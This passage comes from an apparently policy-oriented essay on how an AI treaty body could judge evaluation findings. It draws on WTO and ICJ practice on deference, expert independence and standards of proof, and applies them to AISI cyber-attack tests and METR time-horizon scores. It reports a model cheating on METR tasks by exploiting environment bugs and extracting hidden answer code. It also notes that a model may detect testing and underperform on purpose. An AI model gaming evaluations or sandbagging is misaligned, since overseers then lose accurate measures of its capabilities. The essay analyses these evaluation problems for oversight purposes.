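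The officials had relied on expert judgement where they lacked data. Australia asked the Appellate Body to have panels check the coherence of only an assessor's final conclusions, not the intermediate ones. It also asked that panels accept an expert judgement if it fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. New Zealand opposed both requests in a submission (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2010).

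In the WTO's *Australia – Apples* (2010), the Appellate Body refused both requests. It held that a panel should accept any legitimate underlying science but closely examine the assessor's reasoning from it, including the intermediate steps. This is stricter than the 2008 ruling might suggest, but the two are compatible. In the surveyor's case, the judge can accept the surveyor's damp readings and still check each step of the reasoning in his report.

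The intermediate steps matter because small errors in them can compound. Third World Network reports that Australia's analysis described eight steps by which an infected apple might enter the country. If an analyst multiplies eight probabilities and each is twice as high as it should be, the result is 256 times too high, even though no single estimate looks absurd.

New Zealand also complained about how the analysis handled very unlikely events. The analysis treated a "negligible" probability as anything from zero to one in a million per apple, with all values equally likely, so the average was one in two million. With 100 million apples a year, an event that almost never happens would occur 50 times a year in the analysis. New Zealand was right that this could greatly exaggerate the danger. Australia replied that a risk assessor has to confront scientific uncertainty and sometimes can do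 so only through expert judgement. That is true, but it is also a reason to explain each judgement.

A panel can also defer too much, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Australia – Apples* (2010) observes. New Zealand had proposed milder restrictions on its apples that it said would protect Australia just as well. The panel considered these alternatives cautiously to avoid *de novo* review. The Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced", because a panel defers to a government's risk assessment but has to decide for itself whether an alternative would work. *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) credits the ruling with clarifying how panels should balance deference and thoroughness.

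The same distinction would suit an AI treaty. An appeal body could defer to an evaluator's measurements of what a model can do, but decide for itself whether banning the model's release would be enough, without also halting its training.

### How panels choose and question experts

A panel that checks an assessor's reasoning still needs experts to explain the science. In the 2008 hormones case, the panel collected 71 names from the parties and international organisations. Forty of these experts were available, and 35 sent their CVs and information about possible conflicts of interest. At least one party objected to every candidate but one. The panel excluded candidates who had close links to drug companies or to the officials who made hormone policy, or who were involved in public advocacy, and chose six.

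The Europeans had suggested a review group that would write a joint report. The panel preferred to consult the six experts individually, because a joint text might hide minority views. The experts answered written questions and then attended a meeting where the panel and the parties could question them. The Europeans later complained that the experts' answers conflicted, but if the experts did disagree, it was better for the panel to know.

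The dispute over independence concerned two of the six experts, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had served on JECFA, a joint committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization that evaluates food additives and drug residues. Its work was the basis for international standards that allowed most of these hormones. Boisseau was a member when JECFA assessed all six hormones, and he chaired its 1999 session. Boobis took part in assessing four of them. The new European assessment criticised JECFA's conclusions as outdated and insufficient.

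The panel thought the two experts' experience on JECFA made them more useful. It said that scientists are used to reviewing work that contradicts their own, and that JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so these were not just the two men's personal views. But the Appellate Body held that consulting them about an assessment so critical of their own committee had compromised the panel's independence and denied the Europeans a fair hearing. It did not have to find that either man was biased, because the test is whether there are objectively justifiable doubts about an expert's independence or impartiality.

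The Appellate Body applied this test and rejected the objection to Boobis. He had received money from drug companies, but the Europeans offered no evidence that these companies had links with makers of the hormones or of other veterinary drugs. Boisseau had declared that he had no conflict of interest because he was a civil servant. The Appellate Body replied that public employment does not itself rule out a conflict, and that the panel had to decide whether he had one. But it accepted his disclosure as sufficient because his CV showed his JECFA work.

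According to the WTO (2008), the Europeans took the ruling to mean that a government can challenge the science behind an international standard without having the scientists who produced it advise the panel. This seems right, but it can leave a panel short of advisers. In this case, only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them. A panel can reduce the problem by calling the scientists behind the standard as witnesses, to explain their own assessment but not to advise on the rival one. The Appellate Body could not decide whether the European ban was lawful, so that question was still open after more than three years of litigation.

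### Sample sizes in *Whaling in the Antarctic*

The ICJ had to choose its own standard of review when Australia sued Japan over whaling. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". From 2005 Japan issued such permits for JARPA II, a programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise.

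In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan wanted the ICJ to leave the scientific merits of its whaling programme to the government that issued the permits. The Court replied that the purpose of a killing "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", according to a Lancaster University account (2014). The judges also said it was not their job to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy, so they accepted Japan's stated research aims and asked whether the programme's design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable in relation to those aims.

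Japan planned to catch about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it caught no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales. Its minke catch fell well below the target after the first season, to 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed this partly on protesters who obstructed its ships, but maintained that the programme could still produce useful results.

If Japan's research needed 850 minke whales a year, a catch of 103 would not achieve its aims, and if 103 were enough, Japan had no scientific reason to plan for 850. Japan's expert witness, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set the sample sizes. The Court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could use non-lethal methods instead, according to Scoop's *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a copy of the Court's press release.

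*Whaling in the Antarctic*, an opinion article published by Eco-Business, notes that the Court also criticised the influence of funding considerations on the programme's design, since Japan paid for the research partly by selling whale meat. The Court did not treat the sales alone as proof of a commercial purpose, but a state may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires. The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

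Some researchers, writing in *Science*, praised the judgment as a model for separating scientific questions from other motives. *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a later law article, calls it a missed opportunity. One clear weakness of the test is that the state under review writes the aims. Japan lost partly because its aims were specific enough for the judges to compare with its sample sizes. A state with vaguer aims could defend almost any sample size.

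Later that year, governments used the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) to ask its Scientific Committee to apply a similar test to every research permit, including its sample sizes. This gave the question to scientists who could recalculate the figures. Japan nevertheless began a new programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales, and left the Commission in 2019.

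### The ICJ's reluctance to appoint experts

Three scientists testified in the whaling case, and lawyers for the other side cross-examined them. Four years earlier, in *Pulp Mills*, Argentina failed to prove that a Uruguayan mill had polluted the river the two countries share. The parties in that case presented scientists as members of their legal teams. Nobody could cross-examine them, because they were formally making arguments and not giving evidence.

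The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) called the Court's evaluation of the science methodologically flawed. The two judges said they were in no position to decide whether Uruguay had polluted the river. They argued that the Court should have appointed its own experts, as its Statute allows, or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They also objected to *experts fantômes*, phantom experts whom judges consult in private. Such an expert may be wrong or have an interest in the case, and the parties cannot correct the advice because they do not hear it.

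Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf also regretted the Court's reluctance. In *Declaration of Judge Yusuf*, he argued that a report ordered by the Court would have increased the parties' confidence in its technical conclusions and made the process transparent. In a speech published by the ICJ (2018), Yusuf, by then the Court's president, called the parties' experts undoubtedly valuable but said the Court might still need its own.

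The Court has since become more active. Lima, in a doctoral thesis on its use of experts, sees the Court as having continuously refined its procedures since *Pulp Mills*. In 2016 it appointed two experts to examine the coast where the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua meets the sea, and in 2020 four to help assess Congo's losses in its case against Uganda. In November 2024, before the hearings on climate change, the judges met scientists from the IPCC. The Court announced the meeting publicly, so the scientists were not phantom experts, but the governments taking part in the proceedings had no chance to cross-examine them at the meeting.

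Judges who don't understand a subject may simply adopt the view of an expert the court has appointed. The expert, who is not a judge, then effectively decides the case. This is less likely if the court publishes the expert's report and lets both sides question the expert.

### An appeal against an AI evaluator's finding

Suppose an international team tests a new model, finds that it meets a treaty's trigger, and orders a halt, and the developer appeals. If the appeal body follows the WTO's approach, it will check whether the team used methods that other evaluators recognise as legitimate, whether each conclusion follows from the results, and whether those results support a halt. It will not rerun the tests or judge which side has the better scientists.

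Methods are harder to check in AI evaluation than in toxicology because fewer techniques are settled. The appeal body could instead ask whether the team kept the kind of record recommended earlier for a technical inquiry. It should also compare the team's planned tests with those it completed, as the ICJ compared Japan's planned and actual whale catches. If evaluators planned 200 trials, ran 20 and claim that 20 were enough, they should explain why they planned the other 180. They may have a good explanation, such as an early result too clear to doubt.

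The appeal body's advisers should not include anyone who designed or ran the disputed evaluation, though those people can give evidence about it. A wider exclusion might leave nobody qualified, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A current financial interest in the developer, or in a rival that would benefit from the halt, should disqualify an adviser, but an old job at a different company need not. The treaty body could vet a list of advisers before any dispute begins, when neither side yet knows which objections would help its case.

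A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a more accommodating one next time. To prevent this, the treaty could charge all developers a fee and let an international body assign the evaluators. Using government evaluators would not be enough, because a government may want its own companies to win. If the developer makes the finding itself, the appeal body has little reason to defer to its reasoning.

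Minority views should count, and under a low threshold they can decide the outcome. Suppose eight evaluators put the probability of a dangerous capability at 2 per cent and a ninth puts it at 70 per cent. The average is about 9.6 per cent, just above the 9 per cent threshold used in earlier examples. The appeal body should therefore examine the basis for the ninth evaluator's view. If she found a way of prompting the model that the others had not tried, her opinion deserves more weight than theirs. If she has only a general worry about AI and biology, she is in much the same position as Dr Lucier.

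The Appellate Body let governments rely on a minority scientific view partly because lives might be at stake. That reason supports caution, so it does not justify relying on a minority view that a model is safe. If one evaluator in nine could clear a model, developers would seek out that evaluator.

The WTO is a poor guide to findings that a model has not met the trigger. Its food-safety rules give governments a right to restrict dangerous products but do not require them to, so its panels only review complaints that a government has been too cautious. Under an AI treaty that copied these rules, a developer could appeal against a halt, but nobody could appeal if an evaluator missed a danger. Other governments should therefore have a right to appeal against a finding that the trigger has not been met, and evaluators should have to give full reasons for it so that their reasoning can be reviewed.

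How strictly negative findings should be reviewed depends on how common each kind of mistake is, as well as how much harm it does. Suppose missing a danger is ten times as harmful as a needless halt, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and evaluators misjudge a tenth of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. They will wrongly clear 2 models and wrongly halt 8. If each needless halt does 1 unit of harm, the missed dangers do 20 units in total and the needless halts do 8. But there are 74 negative findings and only 26 positive ones, so the average harm from error is about 0.27 units per negative finding and 0.31 per positive one. Equally strict review is therefore reasonable on these figures. If half the models were dangerous, negative findings would warrant much closer review than positive ones.

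The consequences of a successful appeal should, however, differ between halts and clearances. If the appeal body rejects the reasoning behind a halt, training can resume unless the evaluators correct their mistake. Rejecting the reasoning behind a clearance does not show that the model is dangerous, so the appeal body should send the model to a different team with a short deadline, and pause training in the meantime if the conditions for an interim order are met.

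## Applying the standards to AI evaluation results

Evaluators already publish the kind of results that a treaty body would have to judge. Two examples from 2026 are hard to judge for different reasons. British evaluators gave a model only ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, so luck could explain much of the score. American evaluators had plenty of attempts at a set of software tasks but could not settle how to score them.

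### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the steps would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had done so in 6 of 10 attempts.

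Suppose a treaty halts training once a model "succeeds in at least half of attempts" at this attack. The finder wants to know r, the share of attempts that would succeed over the long run. Assume that the attempts are independent and that, before the test, every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After 3 successes and 7 failures, the probability of each value is proportional to r³(1 − r)⁷. The probability that r exceeds one half is the share of the area under that curve to the right of one half.

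Tossing a coin gives the same answer without calculus. Imagine drawing 11 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for r and one for each attempt, and counting an attempt as a success if its number is below r. With three successes, r is the fourth smallest of the 11 numbers. It is above one half only if at most three of the 11 are below one half, which is as likely as getting at most three heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of tosses, 1 has no heads, 11 have one, 55 have two and 165 have three:

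P(r > ½) = (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2,048 = 232 / 2,048 ≈ 11%

For 6 of 10, the finder needs the chance of at most six heads, which adds the 330 sequences with four heads, 462 with five and 462 with six:

P(r > ½) = (232 + 330 + 462 + 462) / 2,048 = 1,486 / 2,048 ≈ 73%

Both results meet the 9 per cent threshold used in earlier examples. The first result meets none of the standards in the survey of American judges described earlier. The second meets reasonable suspicion, probable cause and the balance of probabilities. It is less than a percentage point below the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence, but their answers varied so much that a finder could reasonably decide either that it meets this standard or that it does not. It is far below their 90 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so presumably below the ICJ's "fully conclusive" standard.

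These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior gives a 50 per cent probability, before any testing, that the model meets the trigger, which is high for an attack that no earlier model had completed. A finder who started at 20 per cent would reach only 40 per cent after 6 successes in 10 attempts. After 3 successes in 10, she would be at 3 per cent, below the lowest threshold. A treaty body should therefore state its starting probability, because with so few attempts it can decide the outcome.

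The two results come from different checkpoints, so their average would not describe any actual model. The developer might still suggest combining them, because nine successes in 20 attempts would bring the probability down to 33 per cent.

### Running the test again

Courts usually have to work with whatever evidence an event left behind, but an evaluator who keeps an unaltered copy of a model can give it the same task again.

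If the newer checkpoint kept succeeding 60 per cent of the time, 12 successes in 20 attempts would raise the probability to 81 per cent, 27 in 45 to 91 per cent, and 42 in 70 to 95 per cent. The starting point would also matter less. The finder who began at 20 per cent would reach 83 per cent after 42 successes in 70.

Extra attempts are fairly cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for an attempt by an OpenAI model at a harder network. At that price, 70 attempts would cost about $12,000. A laboratory trial with 70 novices would be much slower and more expensive, so retesting will help less with biological capabilities.

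Even 70 attempts may be too few to make the finder 95 per cent sure. She would need to see at least 42 successes. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in the long run has only about a 55 per cent chance of reaching that number, because it will often score a little lower in a particular test. With about 160 attempts, the chance of making her that sure rises to roughly four in five.

The size of the test can matter as much as the standard of proof, because a small test makes a low standard unfair to developers and a high standard nearly useless. With ten attempts and a 9 per cent threshold, three successes are enough for a halt, and a model whose true rate is only 20 per cent will get three or more about a third of the time. With a 90 per cent threshold, the finder needs eight successes, and a model whose true rate is 60 per cent will get that many only one time in six.

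With 70 attempts, the low standard requires 30 successes, which the weaker model would almost never achieve. The high standard requires 41, which the stronger model would still miss a little over a third of the time. A developer worried about false alarms should therefore ask for a longer test before a stricter standard.

### A harder test with a setup error

AISI does not need to run more attempts to establish its newest result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one attempt cut short by an unrelated fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

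By the same calculation, 12 successes in 12 attempts make it 99.99 per cent probable that the true success rate is above one half. If the finder counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted attempt as a failure, the probability for that model would still be 99.8 per cent. Either figure would meet any court's standard of proof on whether the results were due to luck.

But a misconfigured router in AISI's network let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as Help Net Security explains. The models still had no login details, but they began further inside than AISI had intended. The results are therefore excellent evidence that the models can take over this network from that position, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Another 70 attempts on the same network would not change this, because each would have the same flaw.

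Repeating a test cannot correct results that understate a model's capabilities either, because a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately underperforms may do so every time.

### One model with three scores

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an American research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks an AI model can handle. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly by timing people. It then gives the model six runs at each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

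In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, shown here with a hypothetical trigger of 40 hours:

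| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Is a 40-hour trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes, by a wide margin |

If the intervals are read as ranges of probability, the first scoring rule gives about a 2.5 per cent chance that the horizon is above 40 hours, which is too low even for the 9 per cent threshold. The second gives perhaps a 75 per cent chance, which is enough for most civil courts. The finder could make the standard of proof stricter or more lenient, but she would first have to choose a scoring rule. More runs would narrow the intervals, but the three estimates would still disagree.

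The right scoring rule depends on what the trigger is for. If a pupil gets full marks in a maths exam by picking the lock of the teacher's office and copying the answers, she deserves no marks for maths, but the school has learned that she can pick locks and is willing to cheat. If a treaty's trigger is meant to detect a model's ability to do long research projects, METR's usual rule seems right. If it is meant to detect models that escape restrictions, the cheating may be the most important result. The treaty should require separate scores for these abilities.

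METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores from OpenAI. This was a reasonable inference from indirect evidence, but a rival government would have been less willing to rely on OpenAI's scores.

A 40-hour trigger would have been a poor choice whatever the scoring rule, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI has a similar difficulty, because the longest task in its set of short cyber tests takes 12 hours and recent models succeed at nearly all the long ones. The problem is getting worse, according to a November report by METR researchers titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

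### Rules of measurement

Unlike a standard of proof, a measurement rule determines what meeting the trigger consists of. The tests by AISI and METR suggest what such rules would have to fix:

- **The copy of the model.** Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, about a month apart in AISI's reports, scored 3 and 6 out of 10.
- **The computing budget.** AISI let each attempt at "The Last Ones" use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit.
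- **The starting position, tools and instructions.** METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.
- **The treatment of cheating and of interrupted attempts.**
- **The number of attempts**, chosen before the first one begins.
- **The version of the test.** When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. A three-hour trigger would have been met on the new tasks but not on the old ones.

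The best token limit for research may be wrong for a treaty. AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, partly so that it can compare models over several years, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A treaty body needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve, so it should usually allow a much larger token budget.

Once the rules are fixed, drafters could write the trigger as a number of successes. If they require 35 successes in 70 attempts and a model only just meets the trigger, the finder will be 50 per cent sure that it would succeed at least half the time, assuming a uniform prior. If they require 30, she will be about 12 per cent sure, and if they require 41, about 92 per cent. By choosing the number, the drafters would in effect choose a standard of proof, and inspectors would only have to count successes. The finder would still need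 a standard for disputes about whether someone had set up the network correctly or tampered with the results.

### The standards compared

The table applies the standards used by courts and inquiries to the same hypothetical trigger, success in at least half of attempts at "The Last Ones". The percentages are the American judges' averages or estimates based on them, because most international bodies have never put a percentage on their standards.

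| Standard | What it would require here | Speed | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Some evidence that the rate could be one half; 3 of 10 might do | A few days | False positives |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable, corroborated results; 6 of 10 would probably do if a second team checked the records | Days, plus the check | False positives, slightly |
| Prima facie case, then rebuttal | A result that would win if the developer did not answer | Adds time for the developer's reply | Depends on the threshold |
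| Balance of probabilities | Over 50%; 6 of 10 is enough | A few days | Neither |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 73%; 6 of 10 is borderline and 12 of 20 is enough | A few days, with more attempts | False negatives |
| Fully conclusive evidence | Perhaps 90% or more; at least 27 of 45, and no serious doubt about the setup | Days for the attempts, longer for the setup | False negatives, strongly |
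| Only reasonable inference | No reasonable harmless explanation, such as leaked answers or a faulty network | Slowest, because someone must check every explanation | False negatives, strongly |

Meeting the strictest standards need not take long. The Gambia waited seven years for a finding of genocide, mostly because of the ICJ's procedure and the difficulty of collecting evidence about past events. Evaluators can run 70 attempts at the same time if they have enough computers, so greater statistical certainty mostly requires more money, not more time. Ruling out harmless explanations takes longer, because people have to investigate each one.

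### Differences from a court case

A treaty body would not have to prove intent, the hardest part of a genocide case. METR's definition of cheating concerns only what a model does, so nobody has to decide whether it meant to deceive anyone. This makes a high standard of proof easier to meet than at the ICJ, if evaluators can test the capability directly.

In other respects a treaty body would be worse off than a court, especially when the developer controls the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, a power that no litigant at the ICJ has over a judgment. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of this review, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal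 oversight.

A later dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it is to check a finding from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reports that METR investigated the company with unusually deep access. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were redacted. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

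Within days, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejects this judgement. METR's estimate does not strictly conflict with Anthropic's judgement, because the estimate concerned a different internal model. But outsiders cannot test how similar the two models are or read the redacted findings. In the same post, thezvi accepts Anthropic's separate finding that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score would have reached it. The complaint is fair, and adopting a standard of proof would not resolve it.

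Deadlines are also much shorter than in court. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. A state accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If capability findings had to keep to a similar timetable, the cyber test would just about fit, because GPT-6 Astra's median attempt at AISI's harder network took 42.6 hours and many attempts can run at once. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, partly because people must review suspected cheating. A five-day limit would therefore push the body towards tests that a computer can mark, even if other tests were better.

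### Rivals who gain from a false finding

Courts routinely hear from parties with a stake in the outcome. Under an AI treaty, however, rival states may also help run the body that makes the finding, as the United States and China would in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Halting an American developer by mistake would help Chinese companies catch up, and a mistaken halt in China would likewise help American companies.

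A rival could produce a false finding from real data. Suppose a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of failing any one safety test by chance. If a rival runs 14 independent tests of this kind and reports only the worst result, it has about a 51 per cent chance of having at least one failure to report. A developer can similarly keep retesting its model until the model looks safe. The treaty body would detect both practices if it combined all the results in the full records recommended earlier for a technical inquiry.

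Another remedy is to give the leading models from every country the same test in the same week. A government would be less eager to loosen the scoring rules if they also applied to its own companies' models. This would stop a rival from inventing a special test for the most capable model, though it would not prevent a false finding against that model.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes some protection against misuse. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and the Executive Council must review any sabotage or military strike under the agreement. But the Council acts by consensus, so either founding member could apparently block a ruling against itself. The safeguards also apply only to inspections and force, so they don't cover exaggerated test results. A rival could base its accusation on secret intelligence, which the accused developer would find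 hard to challenge.

### The case for a low standard

Supporters of a low standard can point out that test results often understate what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues cite AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI believes the models' abilities probably exceed what its hardest test showed.

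But the cyber tests also exaggerate the danger in some ways. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A finder who knows a test is biased should correct her estimate of the probability. If she lowers the standard instead, she will also act on weak evidence from tests without that bias.

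The speed of progress is a better argument against requiring near-certainty. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building the harder network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. A body that waits for near-certainty may reach it only when the model is obsolete. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where retesting takes days, but it still has force for biological capabilities, where a proper trial could take months.

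An attacker needs to succeed only once, as supporters might also point out. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, provided that nobody notices the failures and blocks it. This is a reason to lower the trigger from a success rate of one half to perhaps one in ten, but it does not justify accepting weaker evidence that a model has reached the trigger.

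### The case for a high standard

The usual argument for a high standard is that success in a test may not carry over to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two lead its general index of AI capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that models handle much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests.

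This evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon automate whole research departments. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an AI could carry one out without being able to do an employee's job well. The finder should ask how well the test predicts the danger named in the treaty. If it predicts that danger poorly, the drafters need a better test, because even a nearly certain result would be weak evidence of the danger.

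Sceptics also point to earlier alarms. According to Epoch AI, they note that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no cyber catastrophe. This is only weak evidence of safety, because even if releasing such a model had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, nine out of ten releases would pass without one.

A more serious objection is that frequent false alarms could erode governments' trust. If a treaty body orders a halt whenever the probability that a model meets the trigger reaches 12 per cent, and its estimates are accurate, about 88 of every 100 models halted at that probability will turn out not to meet the trigger. This policy would be right if missing a danger is much worse than halting a model needlessly, just as doctors are right to order biopsies even though most come back negative. But governments may lose patience,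 and some might leave the treaty after the fifth or sixth false alarm.

The finder can count this loss of trust as part of the harm of a false positive. If the loss doubles that harm, so that a missed danger is five times as bad as a needless halt instead of ten, the threshold rises from 9 to about 17 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would be justified only if trust were so fragile that a needless halt was nine times as bad as a missed danger. A treaty body would probably also lose the public's trust if it let a dangerous model through after finding an 80 per cent probability of danger.
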